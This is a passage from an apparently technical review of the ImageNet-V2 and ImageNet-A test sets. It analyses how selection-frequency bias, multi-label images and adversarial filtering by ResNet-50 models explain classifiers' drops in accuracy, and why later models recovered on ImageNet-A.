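The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, since all of them use the same 40 votes. The jackknife also assumes that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and Engstrom and colleagues found that this is only roughly true and probably makes the correction too small. The fitted model could have the wrong shape, although changing the number of free parameters made little difference. The 2018 data have only ten votes per image, too few to determine the size of the correction. But reweighting by ten votes per image narrows the drop by 8.6 points in the 2018 data, starting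 from the unfiltered candidates, and by only 4.4 points in the new data, starting from ImageNet-V2. Engstrom and colleagues therefore expect the true correction to be larger than theirs.

Their methods also don't account for two possible biases. First, some workers select nearly every image and others hardly any, which adds noise that the calculations ignore. Second, the original images were approved by both ImageNet's workers and the later workers, while the new images were approved only by the later workers. If the two groups had slightly different ideas of what counts as a throne, for example, the original images would tend to satisfy both. Either bias could explain some of the remaining 3.6 points.

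### People do almost equally well on both sets

If the new images are harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this on themselves in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*. Five of them labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 original validation images and 1,000 ImageNet-V2 images, choosing among all 1,000 classes.

To prepare, the human labellers practised on other validation images, wrote a 400-page guide to telling similar classes apart, and consulted a dog show judge with 20 years of experience. During the test, they could look at 100 training images from each class. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but a few images took up to 40 minutes.

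The researchers scored both people and models by multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any ImageNet class that fits the image. The table includes the best model in their comparison, a network first trained on a billion Instagram images. The drops are calculated from unrounded scores.

| | Original images | ImageNet-V2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 points |
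| Labeller B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 points |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 points |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 points |
| Labeller E | 97.2% | 96.5% | 0.7 points |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 points |
| ResNeXt with Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |

With 1,000 images per set, each person's drop in accuracy is uncertain by about two points either way, so people may do slightly worse on the new images. Their accuracy clearly falls less than that of the models tested, which all lost between five and eight points.

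The labellers' memory of the images is unlikely to explain the result. Four of the paper's six authors had made ImageNet-V2, so at least three of the five labellers had too. Labellers A, B and C had also reviewed the test images when preparing the multi-label answers, although they then did not look at them for six months. But labellers D and E had never seen the images, and their accuracy fell about as much as A's and B's.

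Labeller A was less accurate than the AdvProp network on the original images but nearly three points more accurate on the new ones. People's smaller drop in accuracy is therefore not just a result of being close to 100%, where a harder test lowers accuracy by fewer percentage points. Judging by the two networks with original accuracies just above and below labeller A's 91.9%, a model that matched this labeller on the original images would score about 86% on ImageNet-V2. Labeller A therefore has an effective robustness of about five points, more than any ordinary change to a network had achieved on this test set.

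### Harder for whom?

These results are compatible with the noisy-matching explanation, because the trained labellers did a different task from the workers whose choices determine selection frequency. A Mechanical Turk worker gets about 20 cents to sort a grid of 48 images, and may miss a small or partly hidden object that a careful person would still recognise. Engstrom and colleagues found that such workers select the new images less often. Shankar and colleagues tested only people with long training, and leave open whether untrained labellers would do equally well on both sets.

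The trained labellers' mistakes also had a different source from the models'. All five labellers got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. Telling similar dog breeds apart depends mostly on knowing the breeds, and both sets contain the same breeds in equal numbers. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the labellers scored between 96.7% and 99.8% on either set, while the best model fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail.

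There is weak evidence that the new images are harder for people too. Labellers took a median of a minute or less on 756 of the original images but only 714 of the new ones. On these quicker images, accuracy drops by 7.2 points for ResNet-50 and 3.9 for the best model, compared with 8.4 and 5.9 on all images. So some of the drop comes from images that people are slow to label, but much of it remains on the images they label quickly.

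Taori and colleagues, who include three of the four creators of ImageNet-V2, use the human results to defend it as a test of robustness. They argue that an ideal classifier would have no substantial drop in accuracy, since people have checked the labels and score about equally on both sets. They do not cite the noisy-matching analysis. Their argument would hold however the harder images got in, because a trained person can still label them. But it doesn't explain why ImageNet-V2 has more of these images than the original set, so it does not refute Engstrom's estimate of the bias.

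### Images with more than one correct label

Top-1 accuracy can count a sensible answer as an error. One image in the original validation set is labelled "picket fence", but the fence is behind a groom and a woman in a gown. A photograph of a shore may not show whether the water is a lake or the sea. If ImageNet-V2 has more of these multi-label images, models will lose top-1 accuracy on it even when they recognise what is in the images just as well.

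Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that much of the drop comes from accepting only one label for images that have several correct ones. By their count, about 48% of the images in ImageNet-V2 have more than one correct label, compared with 16% in the original validation set. Across the 315 models they tested, top-1 accuracy was about 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original set. When they accepted any correct label, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 of the models lost less than one point.

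A threefold difference in multi-label images would be surprising, given how closely Recht's team copied the original procedure. The difference could also come from the relabelling. For the original set, the researchers used the Reassessed Labels (ReaL), which another group published in 2020. For ImageNet-V2, they used their own labels. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how they made them.

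| | Original validation set (ReaL) | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the labels | Several models together | One model, EVA-02 |
| Proposed labels per image | 8 | 20 |
| Extra review by experienced annotators | No | Yes, for 6,425 of the 10,000 images |
| Share of multi-label images | 16% | 48% |

Two annotators looked at each ImageNet-V2 image and ticked every proposed label that fitted. If they disagreed, or had left out the original label, a more experienced annotator reviewed their choices and could add missing labels. The researchers chose to suggest 20 labels to avoid missing any correct ones, and an annotator will usually find more correct labels from 20 suggestions than from eight.

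Shankar and colleagues provide a better comparison, since they used one procedure for both sets. Anzaku's team report their figures from a supplement: 30.0% multi-label images in a sample of 1,000 from the original set, and 34.4% in a sample of the same size from ImageNet-V2. The difference is 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about four, instead of the 32 points that the separate relabellings suggest. (Anzaku's team point out that the ImageNet-V2 sample may not have come from the standard MatchedFrequency version.)

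The share also depends heavily on how carefully people check the images. In their first review, Shankar's team checked 182,597 predictions from 72 models and found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original images. After the labellers had trained and taken the test, they reviewed its 2,000 images again and added labels to 531 of them. This second review probably explains much of the rise from 18.2% to 30.0% for the original set.

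Uneven relabelling also distorts the models' scores. Each additional label gives a model another way to be right, so a more generous procedure for ImageNet-V2 raises accuracy there and artificially narrows the drop. A smaller effect may widen the drop. About 6% of the original images have no ReaL labels and are excluded from the comparison, against just over 1% of the ImageNet-V2 images. If the excluded images are mostly difficult, leaving them out raises the models' accuracy on the original set.

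Even if the results are accurate, they don't support Anzaku and colleagues' strongest conclusion, that models do at least as well on average on ImageNet-V2 as on the original validation set. More than three-quarters of the models still lose at least one percentage point when any correct label counts. Anzaku and colleagues also report that accuracy still differs between the two sets when they compare images with the same number of labels.

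They base that last comparison, and a further claim that the drop shrinks to between 0 and 6 points, on a stricter measure called ASMA. It measures how well an image's correct labels agree with the same number of the model's top guesses. The published formula cannot have produced the published scores, because it averages agreement over all 1,000 classes, including the hundreds that are neither correct nor guessed. A model that got all three labels of an image wrong would still score 99.4%, since it would disagree with the answer on only six classes. Yet the highest ASMA score in the paper, on a set of artificial collages, is 74.5%. The researchers may have instead computed the overlap between the two lists, a common measure, but the text isn't clear enough to confirm this. The 0-to-6-point figure is therefore weak evidence about the size of the drop.

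Multi-label images probably have a real but modest effect on accuracy. On the original set, where between 18% and 30% of the images have several correct labels, accepting any of them raised the accuracy of Shankar's models by a median of 8.9 points. This means that models had a correct answer marked wrong on perhaps a third to half of the multi-label images. At that rate, a 4.4-point increase in the share of such images would lower top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-V2 by one or two points.

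The scores for ResNet-50 fit this estimate. Its top-1 accuracy drops by 12.8 points on the full test sets, and its multi-label accuracy drops by 8.4 points on the samples of 1,000. About half of the 4.4-point difference between these drops comes from the percentage scale. On the probit scale, the increase in difficulty that takes ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 63.3% would take a model from 84.2% to 73.7%, a drop of 10.5 points. The fairer multi-label scoring accounts for only the remaining two points or so, though samples this small leave a wide margin of error.

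### What is left of the drop

Noisy matching accounts for roughly six to eight points of the 11.7-point drop, and the extra multi-label images account for one or two. These effects may overlap, because hurried workers might also be less likely to select an image whose labelled object is in the background. Nobody has applied both corrections together, using the same procedure to relabel both test sets. The unexplained part of the drop is probably between two and five points.

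A real change in the photographs, such as new products or different cameras in later photographs, could explain at most this remainder. It may explain less, because the remainder would also include any overfitting to the original images and the biases that Engstrom and colleagues could not correct. Most of the drop therefore comes from how researchers built and scored the test, and there is little sign that the photographs on Flickr had changed much.

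The errors that noisy matching exposes are still real, since trained people can label nearly all of these images correctly. But the original validation set also contains images of this kind, though fewer of them. When a model loses 12 points on ImageNet-V2, it is mostly because the new test set has more of the kind of images on which the model was already less accurate.

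## ImageNet-A: keeping only the photographs a classifier gets wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs in ImageNet-A largely with a classifier, keeping only those it got wrong. ImageNet-V2, in contrast, was designed to match the difficulty of the original images, and no classifier was run until its images had been chosen. The ImageNet-A paper first appeared in 2019, and the final version in 2021. Many networks that recognised about 90% of ordinary images of the same classes recognised only about 2% of the images in ImageNet-A.

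An adversarial example is an input that an attacker designs to make a model fail, usually by changing an image's pixels very slightly. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker can instead look for an unedited photograph that the model already gets wrong.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering means running a chosen model, called the filter model, on a large pool of examples and building a test set from those it gets wrong. Language researchers were using related methods at the same time because they suspected that models were solving datasets through accidental clues. In one such dataset, SNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) found in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that a model that saw only the second sentence was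 right 72% of the time, so that sentence's wording often revealed the answer.

Le Bras and colleagues studied AFLite, a low-compute filtering method that *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for a test of common sense. AFLite first uses a neural network to turn each example into a list of numbers. It then splits the data at random many times, each time training a simple classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels of the rest. An example's predictability is the share of its predicted labels that are correct. AFLite deletes the most predictable examples and repeats the process on what remains.

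ImageNet-A's filter is harsher. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a thesis by one of the dataset's makers, explains that ImageNet-A keeps only the hardest examples, whereas the language researchers removed only the easiest.

Basart argues that filtering removes the images a model can solve with a simple clue, such as a cow on green pasture, so that a model needs better features to do well on the rest. But the filter deletes every image the network gets right, including a cow it recognised by its shape rather than by the grass. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove examples that are just easy, and their SNLI results suggest that it does. Filtering lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a strong language model, from 92.6% to 62.6%, but it also lowered human accuracy, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Accidental clues may explain much of the model's larger drop, but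 some of the remaining examples were harder for people too.

### Choosing the classes and finding candidates

Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion between them would be a serious error. Mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier shows little about a classifier's faults, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle shows a lot. They also avoided these kinds of classes:

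- rare ones, such as "snow leopard"
- ones whose appearance had changed since 2012, such as "iPod"
- abstract ones, such as "spiral"
- ones that often form the background of a picture, such as "valley"
- ones that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb"

The photographs came from sites including Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, where users post and identify pictures of wildlife. For iNaturalist and Flickr, the researchers relied on labels and tags that users had added, because a search engine's own neural network might leave out the difficult pictures. ImageNet-V2's makers sorted their results by date for the same reason.

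Building ImageNet-A required a very large pool of photographs. Basart notes that filtering only the original ImageNet test images would have left some classes with no images after the first round.

### The filter

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks. One was trained on all 1,000 classes, but the researchers used only its outputs for the chosen 200. The other was trained further on only those 200 classes. Each network classified ten crops of every photograph. In standard ten-crop testing, these are the four corners, the centre, and the mirror images of those five crops.

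The researchers deleted a photograph if either network classified any of its ten crops correctly. They also deleted it if either network gave the right class a confidence above 15%.

Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were much more common than others. To vary the errors, the researchers limited each pairing of a true class with a wrong answer to 15 images on a shortlist. They then chose the final images from the shortlist by hand.

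Graduate students did this work over several months. They memorised the classes so that they could reject any photograph showing more than one of them, and kept only clear, recognisable pictures of the right thing. The finished set has 7,500 images. (The team also built ImageNet-O, which tests whether a classifier notices objects from classes it has never learned.)

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

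Hendrycks and colleagues give the counts for one class, the dragonfly.

| Step | Photographs left | Share kept | Effect on the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 | | Brings in wildlife photographs by the site's users |
| Delete those the ResNet-50s recognise | 8,925 | 11% | Leaves the hardest photographs and most of the wrong labels |
| Allow each confusion at most 15 times | 1,452 | 16% | Makes rare mistakes about as common as frequent ones |
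| Choose by hand | 80 | 6% | Removes wrong labels, unclear pictures and pictures of several classes |

The first filter changes the set most. It removed 89% of the photographs, so in most cases at least one ResNet-50 had recognised the dragonfly or come fairly close. It also raised the share of wrong labels. If 1% of the downloaded photographs, about 814, did not show a dragonfly, nearly all of them would have survived, because the networks would rarely have classified them as dragonflies. They would then have made up about 9% of the 8,925 that remained. The share of pictures with several objects rises too, because a network that names another object counts as wrong. An adversarially filtered set therefore needs much more careful checking than an ordinary one.

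Each wrong answer can appear at most 15 times in the shortlist, which changes the mix of mistakes in the set. If the networks had called 2,000 dragonflies "grasshopper" and 15 "banana", the shortlist would have had 15 of each. The real shortlist has 1,452 photographs, so it must include at least 97 different wrong answers. ImageNet-A therefore shows how many kinds of mistake a ResNet-50 can make, but it is a poor measure of how often the network makes each one.

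In the last step, the students kept about one shortlisted photograph in 18. Hundreds more would have been good enough, so the students' taste also affected the selection. About one in 1,000 of the downloaded dragonfly photographs entered ImageNet-A. A network could score 2% on this set and still recognise most dragonflies on iNaturalist.

### Three changes at once

ImageNet-A differs from the original validation set in its image sources, its selection by model error and its selection by people. A single accuracy score combines the effects of all three differences.

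To measure the effect of the sources, one would score classifiers on a random sample of the unfiltered candidates. The dragonfly counts are only a rough substitute, because each photograph had twenty chances to be recognised and was removed even if it was only nearly recognised. A network that sees each picture once would score below 89%. Still, the counts make it very unlikely that the move to iNaturalist alone could have lowered accuracy on dragonflies to anywhere near 2%.

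Selecting images by model error can lower accuracy even if the images all come from the original source. Le Bras and colleagues used a filter called AFLite to keep the least predictable 40% of ImageNet's images. EfficientNet-B7, one of the best networks at the time, scored 84.4% with the full data and 63.5% with the filtered data. With a random 40% of the training data it scored 78.8%, so about 6 points of the drop come from having fewer training images. The other 15 or so come from the filtering, even though AFLite is far milder than ImageNet-A's filter.

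Selection by people probably raises accuracy, because it removes photographs that even a perfect classifier would get "wrong". But the students might have preferred striking failures to dull ones, which could lower accuracy. Comparing a network's scores on the checked shortlist and on the final images would show which effect is larger.

### The first scores

The two filter networks should score close to zero on ImageNet-A by design. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured 0.21% for a standard ResNet-50, below the 0.5% expected from random guessing. AlexNet scored 1.75%, even though it is about 20 points less accurate on the original images. The ResNet-50's score reflects how the makers chose the images, so it should not count as a fair measure of the network.

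Hendrycks and colleagues therefore trained another ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline. It had the same design as the filter networks but was not used to choose the images, and its accuracy was 2.17%. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 2.16%.

These scores show that the networks share most of their mistakes on such images. Suppose the filter network and a second network each get 100 of 1,000 photographs wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second network would get about 90 of the filter network's 100 failures right and score 90% on a test set made of them. If their mistakes were identical, it would score zero, and the measured scores are very close to that. However, the 15% rule exaggerates the overlap, because it removed the near misses that another network would have been most likely to get right.

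People would probably do much better, because the students had kept only photographs in which they could recognise the object.

The researchers then tried several ways to improve the networks, and the next table gives some of their results. All the rows above ResNet-152 are for a ResNet-50.

| Network or method | What it changes | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Baseline | 2.17% |
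| Adversarial training | Trains on images with small, harmful pixel changes | 1.68% |
| Style transfer | Gives training images the textures of artworks | 2.30% |
| AugMix | Mixes several distortions of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout | Covers random parts of an image | 4.4% |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |
| ImageNet-21K pretraining | Trains first on about 14 million images | 11.41% |
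| ResNet-152 | Adds layers | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-152 | Adds layers and replaces the ResNet's building blocks | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | Uses a transformer, which compares all parts of an image with each other | 28.2% |

Altering the training images added about five points at most. Adversarial training, which protects networks against small pixel changes, made the new ResNet-50 slightly worse. In the 2019 version of the paper, it slightly improved a ResNeXt-50, but the strongest form reduced that network's accuracy on ordinary images of the 200 classes from 89.22% to 81.88%. More data helped only if it was the right kind. Pretraining on Places365, a large collection of scenes, gave an accuracy of 1.56%, while ImageNet-21K, with about ten times as many images as the standard training set, added 9.24 points.

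Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better network designs were the most promising way forward. One of their 2019 results supports this well. They gave a ResNeXt-101 Squeeze-and-Excitation, a component that lets a network use information from the whole image to adjust its features. Accuracy rose by less than one point on ordinary images of the 200 classes but by about ten points on ImageNet-A. They take this as a sign that accuracy on ordinary test images understates progress. But ImageNet-A was filtered using two ResNet-50s, which makes designs harder to compare. A new design could gain on it partly by making different mistakes from a ResNet-50, even if it made just as many on other difficult photographs. Later models, trained on far more images, recovered much of the lost accuracy.

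The researchers also fine-tuned the baseline ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%. It still got less than 2% of these images right with one guess and less than 5% with five. Random guessing would get 0.5% and 2.5%.

This result makes it unlikely that the photographs share one simple peculiarity that a network could learn to handle. The limit on confusions also makes this less likely, because it forces the mistakes to be varied. But 80% of the set is only 6,000 images, or about 30 per class, so the experiment is weak evidence that networks could not learn from a larger set of hard photographs. Le Bras and colleagues found a small benefit from training on hard images. An EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4% on ImageNet-A when trained on the 40% of ImageNet that their filter kept, and 8.5% when trained on a random 40%. It scored 20.6% when trained on all the images, so the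 number of images mattered much more than their difficulty.

### Measuring the distance from ImageNet

The Fréchet Inception Distance measures the shift without using accuracy. It is 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the original validation images, compared with 0.99 for ImageNet's test images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced this measure to judge how closely computer-generated pictures resemble real ones.

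To calculate it, researchers run both sets of images through Inception-V3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record the 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer for every image. They treat each set's numbers as a multivariate normal distribution, with averages μ and a matrix Σ of variances and covariances. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With only one feature instead of 2,048, this becomes

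FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where σ is the standard deviation. If the two averages are 7 apart and the spreads are equal, the distance is 49. If the averages are equal and the standard deviations are 7 apart, it is also 49. In the first case every image has shifted in the same direction, and in the second one set is simply more varied, but the result is the same. With 2,048 features, a total of about 50 could come from an enormous number of different changes.

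Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, show how to split the total distance into contributions from separate directions. They measured a distance of 14.6 between computer-generated pictures and a set of real photographs, and 24% of it came from a single direction, which runs roughly from cluttered scenes to pictures of one object. The same calculation for ImageNet-A could show whether its distance comes mainly from, say, clutter or colour.

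The figure of 50.40 is hard to interpret for two other reasons, both explained in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022). First, smaller sets give larger distances. For one face generator, the distance was 5.30 with 50,000 images in each set and 11.65 with 5,000. ImageNet-A has only 7,500 images, so its size probably adds several points, though this can hardly explain most of the 50.

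The second reason is that Inception-V3 computes its class predictions from the 2,048 features in one simple step. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took 250,000 generated faces and selected the ones whose features best matched those of real photographs. This cut the distance from 5.30 to 1.78, although the selected faces looked no better. ImageNet-A does something like the reverse, keeping only photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong. Inception-V3 probably makes many of the same mistakes, which would increase the distance even if the photographs looked ordinary. ImageNet-A also lacks 800 of the validation set's classes, and a different mix of classes can produce a distance by itself.

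### What the mistakes look like

Basart reports that the researchers looked at tens of thousands of candidate photographs, and they describe several types of mistake.

| Type of mistake | Examples |
|---|---|
| Naming an object whose parts are missing | A candle becomes a jack-o'-lantern, with 99.94% confidence and no pumpkin in sight |
| Relying on colour or texture | A dragonfly near a yellow shovel becomes a banana |
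| Relying on the background | Networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds |
| Stretching a class too far | Shadows become sundials, and digital clocks become keyboards |
| Changing the answer between similar pictures | A swimming alligator becomes a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel |
| Failing on blurred or obstructed pictures | Fog, poor focus or plants in front of the object |

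These descriptions usefully suggest possible causes, but most come from looking at failures, and the researchers did not count how common each type is. If a network misclassifies a picture of a nail on a wooden board, the wood is not necessarily the cause, because wood may be just as common in the pictures the network gets right. Basart's thesis gives stronger evidence for the role of colour. A network confidently classified one picture as a banana, but gave the correct answer after the researchers changed the picture's colours.

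Taesiri and colleagues later tested another possible cause, how the photograph frames the object. They enlarged each ImageNet-A image and cut out the centre, without retraining the network. This raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from below 1% to 14.58%, twice what CutMix had achieved with a retrained network. They also tried many other combinations of size and position, and at least one of the 36 most useful crops gave the right answer for 55.68% of the images. Thirty-six random guesses would succeed for 18%, so luck explains only part of this result. The 55.68% is an upper limit, because a real classifier would have to choose between the crops without access to the correct label.

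The central crops outperformed those near the edges by up to about 25 points, compared with only a few points on the original validation set. *Corner Cases* (2025) links this sort of bias to photographers' habit of putting their subject in the middle. In many ImageNet-A photographs the object is probably small and central. The filter would have tended to keep such pictures, because standard crops cover most of an image and leave a small object small. Taesiri and colleagues warn that a model could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by learning to zoom in on the centre, without getting better at recognising objects in unusual forms.

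## Why later models recovered on ImageNet-A

Many networks from 2019 scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, but by 2020 one had passed 80%. Taori and colleagues found an unusual pattern when they plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on the original validation images of the same 200 classes. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to 0.5% on ImageNet-A, which is what random guessing would give. The trend bends sharply upwards at the ResNet-50's accuracy, and among the most accurate models, each extra percentage point on the original images came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

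The plot already uses logit axes, so the percentage scale does not explain the bend. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) scored a larger collection of 962 models on both sets in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, and the same pattern appears there. Many models below 80% accuracy on the full validation set got almost nothing right on ImageNet-A. Above 80%, ImageNet-A accuracy climbed quickly, but 801 of the 962 models still scored below 30% on it.

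On ImageNet-V2, unlike ImageNet-A, the trend is straight from AlexNet to the best networks. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original images brings only about 1.1 points on the new ones. The next table compares a ResNet-50 with EfficientNet-L2, a very large network trained with 300 million extra images. EfficientNet-L2's ImageNet-A score comes from *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021).

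| Test set | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-L2 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 76.1% | 88.3% | 12.2 points |
| ImageNet-V2 | 63.3% | 80.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2% (retrained) | 83.7% | 81.5 points |

EfficientNet-L2 recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-A, but it still loses 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, where the baseline trend predicts a loss of 8.6. Models therefore caught up faster on ImageNet-A, even though it looked far more severe than ImageNet-V2 in 2019.

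### What a filter model selects

Adversarial filtering keeps photographs that the filter model gets wrong. Some may be hard for every model, for example because the object is tiny or half hidden. Others may be hard only for models that rely on the same misleading clue as the filter model, such as yellow as a sign of bananas.

Suppose we have 1,000 photographs and two models that are each as accurate as the filter. One model is related to the filter and makes the same mistakes, while the other is unrelated and has its own weaknesses.

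| Photographs in the pool | Number | Filter | Relative | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 840 | right | right | right |
| Hard for every model | 40 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Hard only for models like the filter | 60 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Hard only for the unrelated model | 60 | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy on the whole pool | | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the filter's 100 failures | | 0% | 0% | 60% |

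The related model scores 0% on the filtered set and the unrelated model scores 60%, although the two are equally accurate on the pool. If the unrelated model had been the filter, their scores would have been reversed. The scores also depend on the mix of photographs. If 95 of the filter's 100 failures had been too hard for every model, the unrelated model would have scored only 5%.

The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues retrained scored 2.17%, which is evidence that models share many of these mistakes. But it has the same architecture as the model used to filter the photographs, so its score doesn't show whether they are hard for models in general or only for ResNet-50s. DenseNet-121's nearly identical score is better evidence that the difficulty was widely shared, though it is also a convolutional network with the same training images.

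A model can also recover by simply being better than the filter. Suppose that mistakes are nested: a more accurate model fixes some of a weaker model's mistakes and makes no new ones. (Peychev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mania and Sra that found roughly this.) If the filter gets a share e of the pool wrong, a model with accuracy a on the pool has this accuracy on the filtered set:

accuracy on filtered set = 0, if a ≤ 1 − e

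accuracy on filtered set = (a − (1 − e)) / e, if a > 1 − e

If a filter is 90% accurate, e is 0.1. A model that scores 85% on the pool then scores 0% on the filtered set, one at 92% scores 20%, and one at 95% scores 50%. Each point above the filter's accuracy adds ten points on the filtered set, because that set contains only the tenth of the pool that the filter got wrong. Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% of the original images in these 200 classes right, so a slope of eight or more is roughly what we would expect. The match is only approximate, since the ImageNet-A photographs came from a different pool.

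Recht and colleagues chose the images for ImageNet-V2 without regard to which ones models got wrong, so easy images stayed in. Models that gain accuracy on the original test set gain about as much on ImageNet-V2.

### Hard for every model, or only for some

Taori and colleagues conclude from the bend that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder distribution shift. They cite a similar case from language research, SWAG, a multiple-choice test of common sense whose makers used models to filter out easy examples. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new kind of language model, scored 86%. Taori and colleagues take this as further evidence that filtering can create a test that is hard only for the models of its time.

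Hendrycks and colleagues stress instead that their photographs fool every family of models they tested, including vision transformers, which use no convolutions. DeiT-small scored 19.0%, compared with 14.6% for a convolutional network of similar size. They also point out that the ResNet-50s' mistakes on ImageNet-A carried over to both weaker and stronger networks, whereas BERT's mistakes on a language test did not reliably carry over even to GPT-1, a weaker model.

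Both observations are correct, but neither is conclusive. The bend alone doesn't show that the photographs are hard only for ResNet-50s, because the nested calculation produces the same bend without any such photographs. BERT's result on SWAG is ambiguous in the same way, because BERT was both different from earlier models and much better. A low score for every architecture in 2021 doesn't show that the difficulty will last, either.

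Comparing models that are equally accurate on the original images is more telling. Taesiri and colleagues provide such a comparison, because they also built a filtered set, ImageNet-Hard. They filtered images with CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on images and text from the internet. They took images from ImageNet's original validation set and six other test sets, and kept those that CLIP got wrong in all 324 combinations of size and position they tried. After they removed doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained.

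| Model | Original images | ImageNet-A (filter: ResNet-50s) | ImageNet-Hard (filter: CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 71.3% | 1.9% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8% | 9.6% | 18.5% |
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 1.8% | 7.3% |

ResNet-50 and CLIP are about equally accurate on the original ImageNet images, but each scores close to zero on the set it was used to filter (ImageNet-A for ResNet-50, ImageNet-Hard for CLIP). On ImageNet-Hard, CLIP scores lower than even AlexNet, which is 19 points less accurate than CLIP on the original images. A version of CLIP that takes larger images scores 2.0% on ImageNet-Hard, while OpenCLIP models, which another group trained separately, score up to 15.9%. EfficientNet-L2 scores highest, at 39.0%.

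The reversal is lopsided, though. CLIP gets 71% of the ResNet-50s' failures right, but a ResNet-50 gets only 15% of CLIP's. One likely reason is that CLIP had 324 attempts at each image, so the images it got wrong every time are more often hard for every model. Some are also mislabelled. Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong.

ViT-B/32, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, matches the ResNet-50 on the original images but scores 9.6% on ImageNet-A, about seven points more than the retrained ResNet-50. Having a different architecture from the model used to filter the images therefore seems to have helped, but not nearly enough to explain scores of 40% or 80%. Among models trained only on ImageNet, most of the recovery probably came from higher overall accuracy. CLIP's much larger gain also reflects its training data.

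Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, directly tested the effect of the choice of filter. They ran AFLite on the test examples of four language datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter. Stronger filters generally left harder examples. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest models. The ranking of the models changed with the filter, and models built on the same pretrained network as the filter did especially badly.

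They also found that the filters kept too many examples on which human annotators disagreed. ImageNet-A has less of this problem because students checked every photograph. Li and colleagues had volunteers review all 7,500 photographs, and the volunteers rejected only 127, mostly because the photograph showed several objects or the labelled object was missing or unrecognisable.

### Backgrounds and small objects

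Li and colleagues suspected that backgrounds caused much of the difficulty in ImageNet-A. They first ran a ResNeXt-50 network on 100 random ImageNet-A photographs and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions of each image that most influenced the prediction. The network classified only six of the 100 correctly. In about 70% of its mistakes, the highlighted region did not overlap with the object at all. For one stingray, the network predicted "volcano", and the highlighted region was the area around the fish.

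Highlighted regions are only suggestive evidence, so the researchers also removed the backgrounds. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers ran the networks, without retraining, on the contents of the boxes.

| Network | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 25.17 points |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.81% | 29.42% | 24.61 points |
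| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 28.95 points |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 11.20 points |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 14.90 points |

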